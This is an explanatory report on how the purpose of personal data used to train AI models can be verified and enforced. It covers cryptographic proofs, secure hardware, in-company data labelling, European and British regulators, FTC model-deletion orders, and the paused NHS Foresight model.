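Some systems prove how well a finished model performs rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main components of the calculation took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. An auditor could use such a proof to measure how well a company's model predicts resignations without seeing the weights. But a low loss on a patient's words would be no better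 evidence that the model was trained on them than it is in membership inference.

A system called ZkAudit could let auditors check the data more directly. As the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, the developer commits to the dataset and weights and proves that the weights resulted from training. Auditors can later choose a calculation and request its result, with a proof that the result is correct. The hospital could ask whether any of its recordings were in the dataset. It would need to choose the calculation carefully, because a company could defeat a search for exact copies by slightly changing the recordings' loudness.

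*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to extend such proofs to the largest models. The developer would commit to the training procedure, starting weights and dataset, then publish hashes of intermediate results throughout training. A device belonging to the auditor would record the traffic between machines, so the developer could not invent a run that never happened. The auditor would then pick training steps at random, and the developer would prove that a sample of the numbers in each step was correct. If at least 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of a sample of 4,605 missing them all would be at most about 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or 10⁻²⁰.

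They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, whereas an earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs was a 500,000-fold increase. The developer could also commit in advance to a limit on the share of training data that a public classifier would flag, and prove during training that it was staying within that limit. A classifier that flags recordings of medical consultations would be useful for the hospital, although the limit would still let a few recordings through.

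No one has built the system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems. They estimate that a working prototype would take about three years, provided there is coordinated progress on these problems. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after initial training.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A verifier can avoid most of this mathematics by trusting a chip. Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation, in which the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the result with a key that the verifier can trace to the manufacturer. NVIDIA has extended this protection to its graphics processors,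 which do most AI training, and to the connections between them.

Attestation can enforce a limit as well as verify it. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a central service gives decryption keys only to programs that pass attestation and match a policy set by the user. A hospital could encrypt its recordings and release the key only to one approved training program. A company that had the encrypted files could not read them with a different program. The approved program would also have to keep the finished weights encrypted, or the company could take them and use them for recruitment.

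The older and more widely available trusted execution environments protect only the main processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that training large models entirely inside them is often impractical. Its method therefore runs the heavy calculations on an ordinary graphics processor and repeats a random sample of them inside the protected area. This is the same principle as re-running segments of the training.

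The verifier also has to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer. Researchers regularly find side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from information such as timing or patterns of memory use. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect more of these attacks and describe how Google has added a layer of cryptography so that a hardware failure would not expose people's data. Relying on a large chipmaker is probably acceptable for a hospital and a software company, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it a serious weakness for agreements between states, because only a handful of companies make the chips.

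### Purpose labels inside companies

None of these records includes a purpose. Database researchers tried to add one in the 2000s with purpose-based access control. Each item of data has a list of permitted purposes, each request includes a purpose, and the database refuses the request if its purpose is not on the list. However, the database checks the purpose only at the moment of access, so someone who obtains data for a permitted purpose can copy it into another file and use it for something else.

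Meta has built a system called Policy Zones that tracks data further, according to the company's own engineers. It replaced access lists, which Meta (2024) says became unworkable because they required constant audits and separate copies of the data for each purpose. In Policy Zones, an engineer labels a dataset, and the software checks each later use while the program is running. Anything derived from the data must carry restrictions at least as strict, or the software blocks the transfer.

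The labels also carry over to AI models. Meta (2025) gives the example of a spam filter trained on information about messages, such as delivery times. When a training program reads the labelled data, it takes on the label, and so does the finished model. The program also has a "model type", which records its business purpose, and the software checks whether the label allows that purpose. This comes close to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal to bind a model to the purpose of its training data, but it works only within one company.

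Meta reports that the system analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. It took years to build, and applying one complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, by Meta engineer Marsala, describes three early designs that seemed sound but had gaps and had to be redesigned. One used a single policy for every purpose requirement.

Engineers can still override the labels that the software assigns to a training program, and an approved "reclassification" can remove a label from data that no longer needs it. The software has trouble following data through some programs written in general-purpose languages, so Meta still keeps that data separate.

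If the hospital and the recruitment company were departments of one firm, such a system could stop a recruitment engineer from loading the depression detector by mistake. It would be less effective against an engineer who declared the wrong model type, and it would not stop managers who changed the rules. An outside regulator would have to rely on the firm's account of its labels.

Google's confidential federated analytics gives outsiders more to check, but for a much narrower task. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses it to find new words that people type on Android phones. Each phone encrypts its words and attaches a list of the processing steps it allows. A key service running in secure hardware releases the decryption key only to attested programs on that list. The programs count the words, add random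 noise to hide any one person's contribution, and release only the common words with approximate counts. In two days, Google found 3,600 Indonesian words that its keyboard was missing.

The programs are open source, and their signatures are in a public log that each phone checks before it uploads anything. Outside researchers can therefore compare the code with Google's description, which they cannot do with Meta's labels. Van Overveldt and Ramage planned to use the same approach to train the keyboard's models.

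They write that people can be confident that their data "cannot be used for any other purpose". This is true in a limited sense. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a later version for Google's Recorder app, in which a language model with 4 billion weights reads transcripts inside the secure hardware and answers a question about each one. Google's developers can change the question frequently, from the topic of a recording to whether the user is frustrated, because the system only ever releases noisy totals. The system therefore restricts who can see the data and the form of the results. Google could use the totals to improve the app or to plan an advertising campaign, and the attestation would be the same.

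### Runs that nobody declares

All of these systems cover only the training runs that someone submits to them. A software company could give an inspector a perfect proof for a model it trained on its own interviews, while using the hospital's recordings to train another model on a different machine.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider agreements between states on training that uses thousands of AI chips for months. They treat checking the declared work as half of the verification problem. Inspectors would also have to account for all the computing in known data centres and find any hidden ones. Power meters and devices that monitor traffic between chips could show whether a data centre did more work than its operator declared. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical methods could be evaded until much more research is done. Whistleblower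 programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work.

It would be even harder to find an undeclared run that breached an ordinary purpose limit. The fine-tuning in *ReplayAudit* took about six minutes and used roughly 55 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single high-end chip. A recruitment company could adapt a leaked copy of the depression detector in an afternoon on a rented machine, and power readings would not distinguish that run from the other work in the data centre.

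A regulator could reduce the problem of undeclared training runs by requiring a record for every model in use instead of trying to find every run. A recruiter would then have to show that the model scoring its applicants matched a verified training record. The company could still train a second model in secret, but it would also have to hide the model's use. The hospital could also keep the recordings encrypted and release the key only to attested programs, which would block undeclared runs as long as no unencrypted copy had leaked.

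### Turning a purpose into a list

The records show which data and code the developer used, but someone still has to infer the purpose from them. Even a zero-knowledge proof would not solve this problem, which Tschantz and colleagues' analysis raised, because developers with different purposes can choose the same data and code.

The usual reply is that a verifier can check a purpose limitation without knowing anyone's intentions if someone first translates the purpose into a list of permitted data, code and recipients. Meta's labels and Google's lists of processing steps rely on this. For the depression detector, the list might allow only the volunteers' recordings, one approved training program and a set of named psychiatric clinics. Hashes and attestation could verify the recordings and the program. If the weights stayed on secure hardware, the key service could block anyone except the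 clinics from running the model.

A regulator can enforce a list of permitted recipients far more easily than a purpose. If a software company isn't on the list, it is in breach as soon as it receives the model, and the regulator doesn't need to argue about why the company wanted it.

But the list works only as well as it captures the intended purpose. Kirti, a Meta engineer, says in *Approaches and Challenges to Purpose Limitation across Diverse Data Uses* that the industry does not yet have a well-defined concept of how to translate purpose restrictions into code and data. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that checking a technical rule does not show whether the rule achieves the policy's aim, so whoever writes the list has to judge that beforehand. If the hospital lists "clinics", a clinic can use the detector on people applying to work there as nurses. If it lists only psychiatric wards,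 a stroke ward can't use the detector to find depressed patients, although many of the volunteers would probably approve of that use.

The GDPR's compatibility test handles such cases by weighing the context and consequences of each new use, which a fixed list cannot do. A more detailed list could anticipate some of them, but Meta's experience suggests that adding detail has limits. The company first wrote elaborate rules to capture the subtleties of each policy, but engineers struggled to understand why the software had blocked their work. Meta then replaced the rules with simple labels and moved the difficult cases into the reclassification process, where human experts review some of them.

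## Data protection regulators: what supervision has found and enforced

Unlike the Meta employees who settle difficult cases inside the company, a data protection regulator is independent of the developer and can demand its records, enter its premises and order it to stop. In practice, regulators have supervised AI training largely by reading what companies send them and asking for changes. This has changed many products and led several companies to drop plans to train on private messages, but it has produced much less public evidence about whether companies kept to their declared purposes afterwards.

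### How specific a training purpose must be

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's data protection regulators, accepts in its Opinion 28/2024 that a developer may not know every later use of an AI model when training starts. It still expects the developer to describe the type of model, its intended functions and whatever the developer already knows about the context in which people will use it.

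CNIL takes a similar position and also recommends that developers name the riskiest capabilities they can foresee, the functions they have excluded by design and how they will release the model. The hospital could follow this advice by declaring "a model that estimates depression from speech, for psychiatric clinics only and not for assessing job applicants". A contract with a recruiter would plainly contradict that declaration. But the extra details are only good practice, so a developer can leave them out and declare only the capability, which is what the recruiter wants to buy.

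Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), argued in a 2024 consultation that developing a generative model and building an application on top of it are different purposes, and that a developer has to explain each one. SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024) reports that the ICO kept its position on purpose limitation after the consultation. Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* reports that it has since promised new guidance on the subject. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, added advice on purpose limitation to its generative AI guidance in October 2025.

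On any of these approaches, "a language model that answers questions, summarises documents and translates" would probably pass, although it rules out very little.

The guidance covers reuse in less detail. Opinion 28/2024 expressly excludes the compatibility test in Article 6(4), and the EDPB planned separate guidelines on further processing for late 2026. In July 2026 it adopted a draft on a narrower subject, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Web scraping is the automated collection of material from websites. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, according to Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* (2026).

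In its draft, the EDPB confirms that purpose limitation applies to companies that scrape personal data for training. But the draft covers only data from outside the company, so it doesn't address platforms that train on what their own users posted or sent. The bar on incompatible reuse should matter most for these platforms, because they first collected the data for another purpose. A company that scrapes websites to train a model collects the data for training from the start, so it has no earlier purpose of its own to depart from.

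For scrapers, the purpose therefore limits collection mainly through data minimisation, the duty to collect only what the purpose requires. The EDPB suggests defining precise collection criteria, filtering out certain categories of data, avoiding websites whose operators clearly oppose scraping, and replacing some real data with synthetic data. An inspector could check much of this from a list of excluded sites and the settings of the scraping program, but it is harder to determine which data a general-purpose model doesn't need.

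Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* notes that the draft, unlike Opinion 28/2024, explains how a developer can describe its legitimate interest in a general-purpose model whose end use is undecided. This helps developers comply, but it also confirms that they can start collecting data before deciding what the model is for.

Sensitive data causes a further problem. A scraper that collects a public forum may pick up someone's account of their depression, and the developer may not find out until afterwards. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, sets out four conditions under which the EDPB thinks such incidental collection may escape the strict ban on processing health data:

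- the processing resembles what a search engine does
- the developer did not intend to collect such data
- it was genuinely difficult to tell beforehand whether the scraper would capture any
- the developer takes measures to prevent its dissemination

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the EDPB's frankness about these difficulties but says the board does not always adjust its requirements to account for them. That criticism seems fair, because a rule that nobody can fully meet gives regulators grounds to act against almost any developer and leaves honest developers with little idea of how much effort will be enough.

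### What the Irish regulator sees

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead regulator under the GDPR. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (DPC, 2026), published in September 2026, covers the DPC's dealings with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, according to a DPC news release (2026). The systems included language models, facial recognition, age checks and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

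A quarter of the engagement between Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) and companies concerns AI, and 79% of that concerns generative AI, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* lists 1,222 supervision engagements on all subjects in 2025, including 498 with multinational technology companies. The DPC started 57% of them and companies started the rest.

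Supervision is voluntary, separate from the DPC's formal inquiries, and usually takes place before a company starts processing the data. The DPC's staff assess the company's briefings, risk assessments and descriptions of its safeguards. They read thousands of pages of these over the five years. Most of the AI engagements ended with recommendations. For example, Arthur Cox reports that the DPC was concerned about the transparency of a chatbot at Etsy, an online marketplace, and about how long it kept data. Etsy responded by adding a link to its help centre and an explicit reference to retention.

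The most common problem was transparency, which came up in 72% of the supervision decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Some companies had reasons for saying little, such as a fear that fraudsters would learn to evade a fraud detection system. The DPC replied that companies must still explain the processing beforehand, even if they also explain it afterwards.

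The DPC also lists improvements in the legal basis for processing, data minimisation and the protection of children, but not in purpose limitation. Companies may still have used data for purposes other than those they stated. A regulator can judge a privacy notice by reading it, but a change of purpose usually happens later, and a regulator that works from launch documents would have to go back and look for it.

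Supervising AI products early helps because a company can still leave the data out if the DPC objects before training. After training, someone has to decide what to do with the weights. In 2024 the DPC found weak legal grounds, poor transparency and missing safeguards in companies' plans to train on Europeans' data, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*. It intervened in several of these cases.

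The method depends on companies describing their plans accurately, which they may not do. During a long inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China, the company told the DPC that it did not store European users' data on servers there. In April 2025 it admitted that it had recently found some. The DPC fined it €530 million the following month for the transfers and for poor transparency. It then opened a second inquiry, which included an inspection of TikTok's offices, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The correction came from TikTok even though the data was on identifiable servers, which are much easier to examine than the influence of a dataset on a model.

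In August 2024 the DPC asked Ireland's High Court for an order against X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* calls this step unprecedented. X undertook to stop using posts it had processed between May and August of that year, and later made the undertaking permanent. This would not by itself remove anything a model had already learned from the posts.

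In the same year the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google should have assessed the risks to people's data before training its PaLM 2 language model, and whether it did. An inspector can answer the second question by asking for the assessment and checking its date.

It is hard to judge how well supervision works overall, because the DPC is describing its own results and no comparable group of companies went unsupervised. The DPC also stresses that its engagement is not advance approval, so a product that has been through the process may still break the law.

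### Private messages and AI agents

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced its clearest success so far in preventing data reuse. AI agents can read a user's email or direct messages to answer them or arrange a meeting, and several companies had planned to train their models on data that their agents and similar tools extracted from such messages. The DPC reports that these companies have committed not to do so (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026).

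This is ordinary purpose drift, in which the user connects the mailbox to get a task done and the company then wants the messages for training. The people who wrote to the user are worse off, because they probably do not know that an agent is reading their messages and have had no chance to object. The DPC considers training on private communications a serious intrusion that breaches the GDPR. Several companies have also agreed not to train on specially protected data such as health information, and talks on that and other issues continue.

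The DPC did not name the companies or publish their commitments. It said it "will work to ensure" that the companies meet them, and will take further action if necessary. It did not describe a method for checking this, a timetable or a role for an outside auditor.

Anyone checking compliance would first have to decide what counts as a private communication. If a user asks an agent to summarise an email, the email's text may end up in the conversation log, and a company that trains on those logs would have to find and remove it. The DPC's reference to data extracted "through interactions with an agent" suggests that the commitments cover this case, but much would depend on their exact wording.

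The DPC could then demand each company's list of training sources and compare it with the records of its data systems. Labels like Meta's would make this easier.

It could also run a test of its own, using the random numbers that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Inspectors would open ordinary accounts, connect them to an agent and exchange 200 messages, each containing a number drawn at random. Later they would ask the company for the probabilities its new model gives to each true number and to the alternatives they might have drawn. If the company never trained on the messages, each true number has an even chance of landing in the upper half of the ranking. The inspectors would expect about 100 of the 200 to do so, and

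P(120 or more in the upper half) ≈ 0.3%

A result of 120 would therefore be strong evidence of a breach, even if no single message proved anything. As with other membership tests, a result near 100 would not prove compliance, because the company might have filtered out long numbers before training. But the test is easy enough to repeat for each new model, and a company that didn't know which accounts belonged to the DPC would have to take the risk of detection seriously.

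### Ten developers' commitments to the ICO

The ICO chose 11 developers of large general-purpose models for a supervision programme in 2025. It selected them by the risk of a breach, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of them had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok.

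The ICO wants developers to identify a legal basis for training, explain it properly, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026). Keeping to a purpose is not a separate item on this list, but *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (Privacy Laws & Business) describes two changes that do concern purposes. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain its separate purposes at each stage of developing a model. Apple will state its purposes for training data, and describe its exclusion filters, in its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, in which a company weighs its own interest in the data against the interests of the people concerned.

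These changes make the declared purpose more specific, so an auditor has something definite to compare with a company's conduct. The ICO is also monitoring whether the companies follow through. It can check a new privacy policy by reading it, but would need access to the training data to find out whether Apple's filters work.

The ICO concedes that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with British data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. Strict enforcement might affect every large developer at once, but waiting for better technology leaves the law partly unenforced. The ICO has chosen to negotiate changes company by company, which is understandable but makes it harder for outsiders to tell what the legal limits are.

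In *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, advises developers who publish the weights of a model trained on personal data to consider that they will not control how others use the model. It does not oppose open release itself.

### Fines and orders to stop

Large fines under the GDPR are fairly common, but few test a limit on training. The DPC's fines in 2024 came to more than €652 million, a total that Simmons & Simmons mention alongside the DPC's work on AI. The DPC fined LinkedIn over targeted advertising, and Meta over a data breach and badly stored passwords.

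Orders to stop processing data come closer to enforcing a purpose limit. In June 2025 the DPC fined Ireland's Department of Social Protection €550,000 over the facial templates (measurements that software uses to recognise a face) it made when people registered for a public services card. The DPC also gave the department nine months to find a valid legal basis or stop processing the templates, McCann FitzGerald report. The department is likely to obey because it is part of the government, and the DPC can easily visit its offices in Dublin.

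An order has much less effect on a company that stays out of the regulator's reach. Clearview AI, an American firm, copied billions of photographs from the web to build a face search engine, which it sold to police forces. In October 2022 CNIL fined it €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting photographs of people in France and to delete those it had. Clearview had two months to comply and prove it. It sent no proof, and in 2023 CNIL added a penalty of €5.2 million. Requiring the company to prove compliance lets a regulator establish a breach without finding the data, but the regulator still gets neither the money nor the deletion if the company ignores the order.

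European regulators may also order a company to delete a model. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB lists the possible responses to unlawful training, which include a fine, a temporary limit on processing and erasure of the unlawfully processed data. If milder measures would not work, a regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. However, the opinion says that unlawful training should not affect the later operation of a model that is anonymous. The board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, whether directly or through queries, is insignificant.

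### Deleting the model

The United States has ordered deletion more often. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has no general rule on purpose limitation, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices and against breaches of some specific laws, such as the one protecting children's data online. A company that trains a model on data it obtained or kept by breaking a promise may therefore have to delete the model as well as the data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders to give up unlawful profits.

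The best example for purpose limits is the FTC's case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. Everalbum told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most of them. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. It used faces from users' photos to develop recognition software, which it sold to other businesses. The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete former users' photos, the facial measurements it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

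| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Collecting Facebook users' data through a quiz that promised not to identify them | The data, and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misleading users about face recognition and the deletion of photographs | Photographs, facial measurements, and models developed with users' photographs |
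| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without parents' permission | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Edmodo (2023) | Collecting children's data through a school platform without valid consent, and using it for advertising | Models and algorithms developed with the data |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Using face recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards, and wrongly flagging some as shoplifters | The images and any algorithms developed with them; it also had to tell third parties to delete theirs |

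Everalbum itself had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand further reports and records, but its order did not require an outside expert to examine the company's computers. The penalty for lying is a good reason to believe a company with a lot to lose, but it offers less assurance if a former employee has kept a copy of the weights, because the person who signs may not know.

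An expert could not have proved that every copy was gone, either. But if the regulator had kept a copy of the model before ordering the rest destroyed, a test of whether one model was derived from another could sometimes catch a company that kept using the model it was told to delete.

Deletion also harms some companies more than others. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, told reporters that it had already released a newer model that used none of the app's photographs, so the order came too late to do it much commercial harm. A developer of a large general-purpose model could lose an enormous investment if it had to delete the weights because of one unlawful dataset. That prospect would be a powerful deterrent, but a regulator or court may hesitate to order deletion if the dataset was a tiny part of the training data. None of the orders in the table concerned a large general-purpose model.

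A regulator must also find out that the reuse happened. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave photographs of its users to Clarifai, an AI company in which some of OkCupid's founders had invested. The users had posted the photographs to find a partner, and Clarifai used them to build a database of faces. *The New York Times* made this public in 2019. In 2022 the FTC went to court to make OkCupid's owner, Match Group, hand over documents for its investigation. Most AI models are in commercial use for less than eight years, so an order to delete one after such a delay may remove a model that no one uses any more.

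### What the Digital Omnibus would change

Article 88c of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, with safeguards including an unconditional right for people to object. The provision is Article 88bis in the version that the Council of the EU agreed in October 2026.

In *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU presents its position as a simplification, intended to streamline the rules on data, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents. Defenders of the change can also argue that it departs little from current practice, since the EDPB already accepts that legitimate interests can justify AI training if the developer needs the data and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

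The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, sees a much larger change. In its *AI* (2026), Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the law would assume that a company's interest prevails, even for people who were never its customers and for messages they wrote decades ago. It says the Council's only safeguards refer to duties that apply anyway, such as the ordinary right to object in specific cases. It also criticises the Commission for using a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

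In KIberblick's milder account of the same text, developers still weigh their interests against other people's. The difference may be about who has to prove what. A company that must show its interest prevails has to write down what the data is for and why it needs it. If the law presumes that the company's interest prevails, a regulator or an individual has to show the opposite, usually with less information. Apple has agreed to state its training purposes in several documents, including the legitimate interests assessment, and a presumption would give companies less reason to write that assessment carefully.

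The bar on incompatible purposes would remain, so a platform that collected messages to deliver them would still have to explain why training is compatible with that purpose. So noyb's claim that companies could use old data "with virtually no restrictions" is too strong as a description of the law. It may be closer to the truth in practice if regulators and courts come to assume that a use the legislature has expressly favoured is also compatible.

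The proposed definition of scientific research would loosen the purpose rule more directly. Unlike the research exception in copyright law, it depends on the activity rather than the kind of institution, so a regulator would have to decide whether a company's training run was research, product development or both.

Noyb notes that Ireland holds the Council's presidency during this stage of the work, and that most of the big American and Chinese AI companies have their European headquarters there. The Council and the European Parliament can't agree on a final text until the Parliament has settled its own position. Until a final text takes effect, the DPC can use the existing rules to hold companies to their commitments on private messages.

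## Case report: the NHS Foresight model and data collected for Covid-19

The DPC has to rely heavily on what companies tell it about their use of private messages. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had far more control over the Foresight AI model. University researchers trained Foresight on the records of about 57 million people. The records and the model stayed on a computer system that NHS England managed, and its staff checked anything researchers wanted to take out. But family doctors (GPs) had supplied some of the data for Covid-19 research only. Their representatives objected after a press release announced the model in May 2025, and NHS England paused the project within a month.

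### A model of medical histories

Foresight treats a patient's history as a series of events and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier version that also learned from the free text in hospital records, and reports that five clinicians tested it on simulated patients. Two London hospital trusts had trialled it, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in the work.

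Researchers at University College London and King's College London used Meta's Llama 2 for the national version, as Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes training data of more than 10 billion events, including hospital admissions and vaccinations, dated from November 2018 to December 2023. Because the model was trained on all of the more than 40,000 types of event in the data, it could estimate the chance of almost any of them, including many with no obvious link to Covid-19.

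Public descriptions of the data differ. The developers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), give 57 million people and about 8 billion events, while their poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million people and 13 billion events. The figures may describe different versions of the dataset. A published hash of each version would have let an auditor check later which one the researchers used.

The dispute was over the GP data. In 2020 the health service began collecting, for Covid-19 purposes only, the coded medical history of every patient in England who had not opted out. This description comes from *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records. The complaint is the most detailed public account of how the project got its approval, but its claims of wrongdoing are one side's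 allegations.

### What the secure environment controlled

Foresight's secure data environment ran on computing power from Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks. NHS England says neither could see the data or the model. It also told Digital Health News that results could leave the environment only after a member of NHS staff had checked that nobody could use them to identify a patient (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025).

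That check protects privacy but does not test purpose, so a table showing how well Foresight predicts kidney disease could pass even if the table had nothing to do with Covid-19.

Many such environments follow the "Five Safes", a framework from Britain's Office for National Statistics that covers people, projects, data, settings and outputs. A host can check settings and outputs fairly mechanically, for example by checking whether a file has left the system. But to decide whether a project is safe, someone has to judge what the research is for, ideally before it starts.

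The health service had also "de-identified" the records by replacing names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code. The rest of each record stayed intact and linked. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three or more children. Her children's birth dates are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knew them could find her other diagnoses. The ICO's guidance treats such pseudonymised data as personal data, so the GDPR still applied to Foresight's training data.

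medConfidential's later article *The Adolescent Health Study* alleges that the researchers' organisation had no internal barriers within the environment, so any of its projects could use all the data it held there. If that is true, access permissions would not show which datasets went into Foresight. An auditor would need the training program and its logs, which NHS England could presumably still examine.

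### One approval for many projects

The researchers got access through a consortium that the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre had brought together to study Covid-19 and cardiovascular disease. The centre is part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). Individual projects ran under the consortium's single data sharing agreement with NHS England.

medConfidential cites minutes that show an advisory group of GPs discussing the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight started in 2023. By then, HDR UK's own Approvals and Oversight Board was deciding on new projects, usually within about a month. medConfidential searched the minutes of the GPs' group and of NHS England's independent data advisers and found no review of Foresight. It alleges that HDR UK in effect approved its own use of the data.

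NHS England replied to the criticism that the GPs' advisory group had reviewed the agreement. The criticism and the reply can both be true, because the agreement and the project are separate. The group met in 2021 and could hardly have assessed a generative model that researchers began building two years later. The work changed a great deal while its declared purpose remained Covid-19 research.

medConfidential accepts that an umbrella agreement made sense in 2020, when researchers needed answers within weeks, but objects that HDR UK was still using the same process in 2025.

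### The announcement and the pause

The press release of 7 May 2025 described a model that could predict hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses. In the version from NIHR UCLH BRC, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, lead researcher Chris Tomlinson said the team wanted a model to benefit "all patients, with all conditions". The British Heart Foundation presented the model as a way to understand the risk of heart disease. medConfidential says the original publicity barely mentioned the Covid-19 limit and that web pages changed after the protests.

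The developers had disclosed the limit, however. A footnote in *UK AI 2025* says the data was available "for COVID-19 related research only", and the slides add that the same agreement restricted the model and its predictions. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to require something similar.

Later in May, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The committee said it had not known that anyone was training an AI model on GP data collected for Covid-19 research. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO, as Pulse reports in *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*. GPs have their own legal duties as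 controllers of their patients' records, and the RCGP (2025) wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

NHS England agreed to the pause and asked its data protection officer to review the project. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of its data advisers' meeting on 5 June, records this under "any other business". The officer was looking at data sharing within the secure environment. NHS England had already told the researchers that they could not start new projects under the agreement, and a last set of projects would come to the advisers the following week. The minutes record only that the advisers noted the update and thanked the official who gave it. The advisers were not asked whether Foresight had kept to its purpose, and they did not comment on it.

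The pause was quick and apparently effective. The researchers lost access to the data and their own model, and NHS England did not have to search anyone's computers for copies. Unlike CNIL with Clearview, NHS England controlled the model. Even medConfidential, which thinks the project broke the law, understood that NHS England held it in a locked folder.

The last set of projects then went through the ordinary process. medConfidential reports that the advisers at first declined to support most of them, then supported eight after changes, with a warning that published results "would need to flow from COVID-19 purposes". The advisers also wanted each application to be open about any models the project would create. Foresight seems to have missed this sort of review.

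### The unpublished reviews

NHS England does not appear to have published its data protection officer's findings, and there is no public ICO decision on Foresight. An entry in the ICO's disclosure log, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), shows that the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone requested it. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) refers to an investigation report that "seems not to be public".

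The only available account of the ICO's conclusions is therefore medConfidential's. According to the group, the ICO found that NHS England was the controller and HDR UK was not, which removed the basis of the complaint against HDR UK. The group also says the ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid-19 project, but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. medConfidential considers the finding about HDR UK mistaken, because HDR UK's board chose the projects. medConfidential is a party to the dispute, and without the ICO's reasons, outsiders cannot tell how closely the ICO examined Foresight's purpose.

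NHS England hosted the data, decided who had access, promoted the model and then had its own officer review it. That is a good reason to publish the review, though it does not mean the review is wrong.

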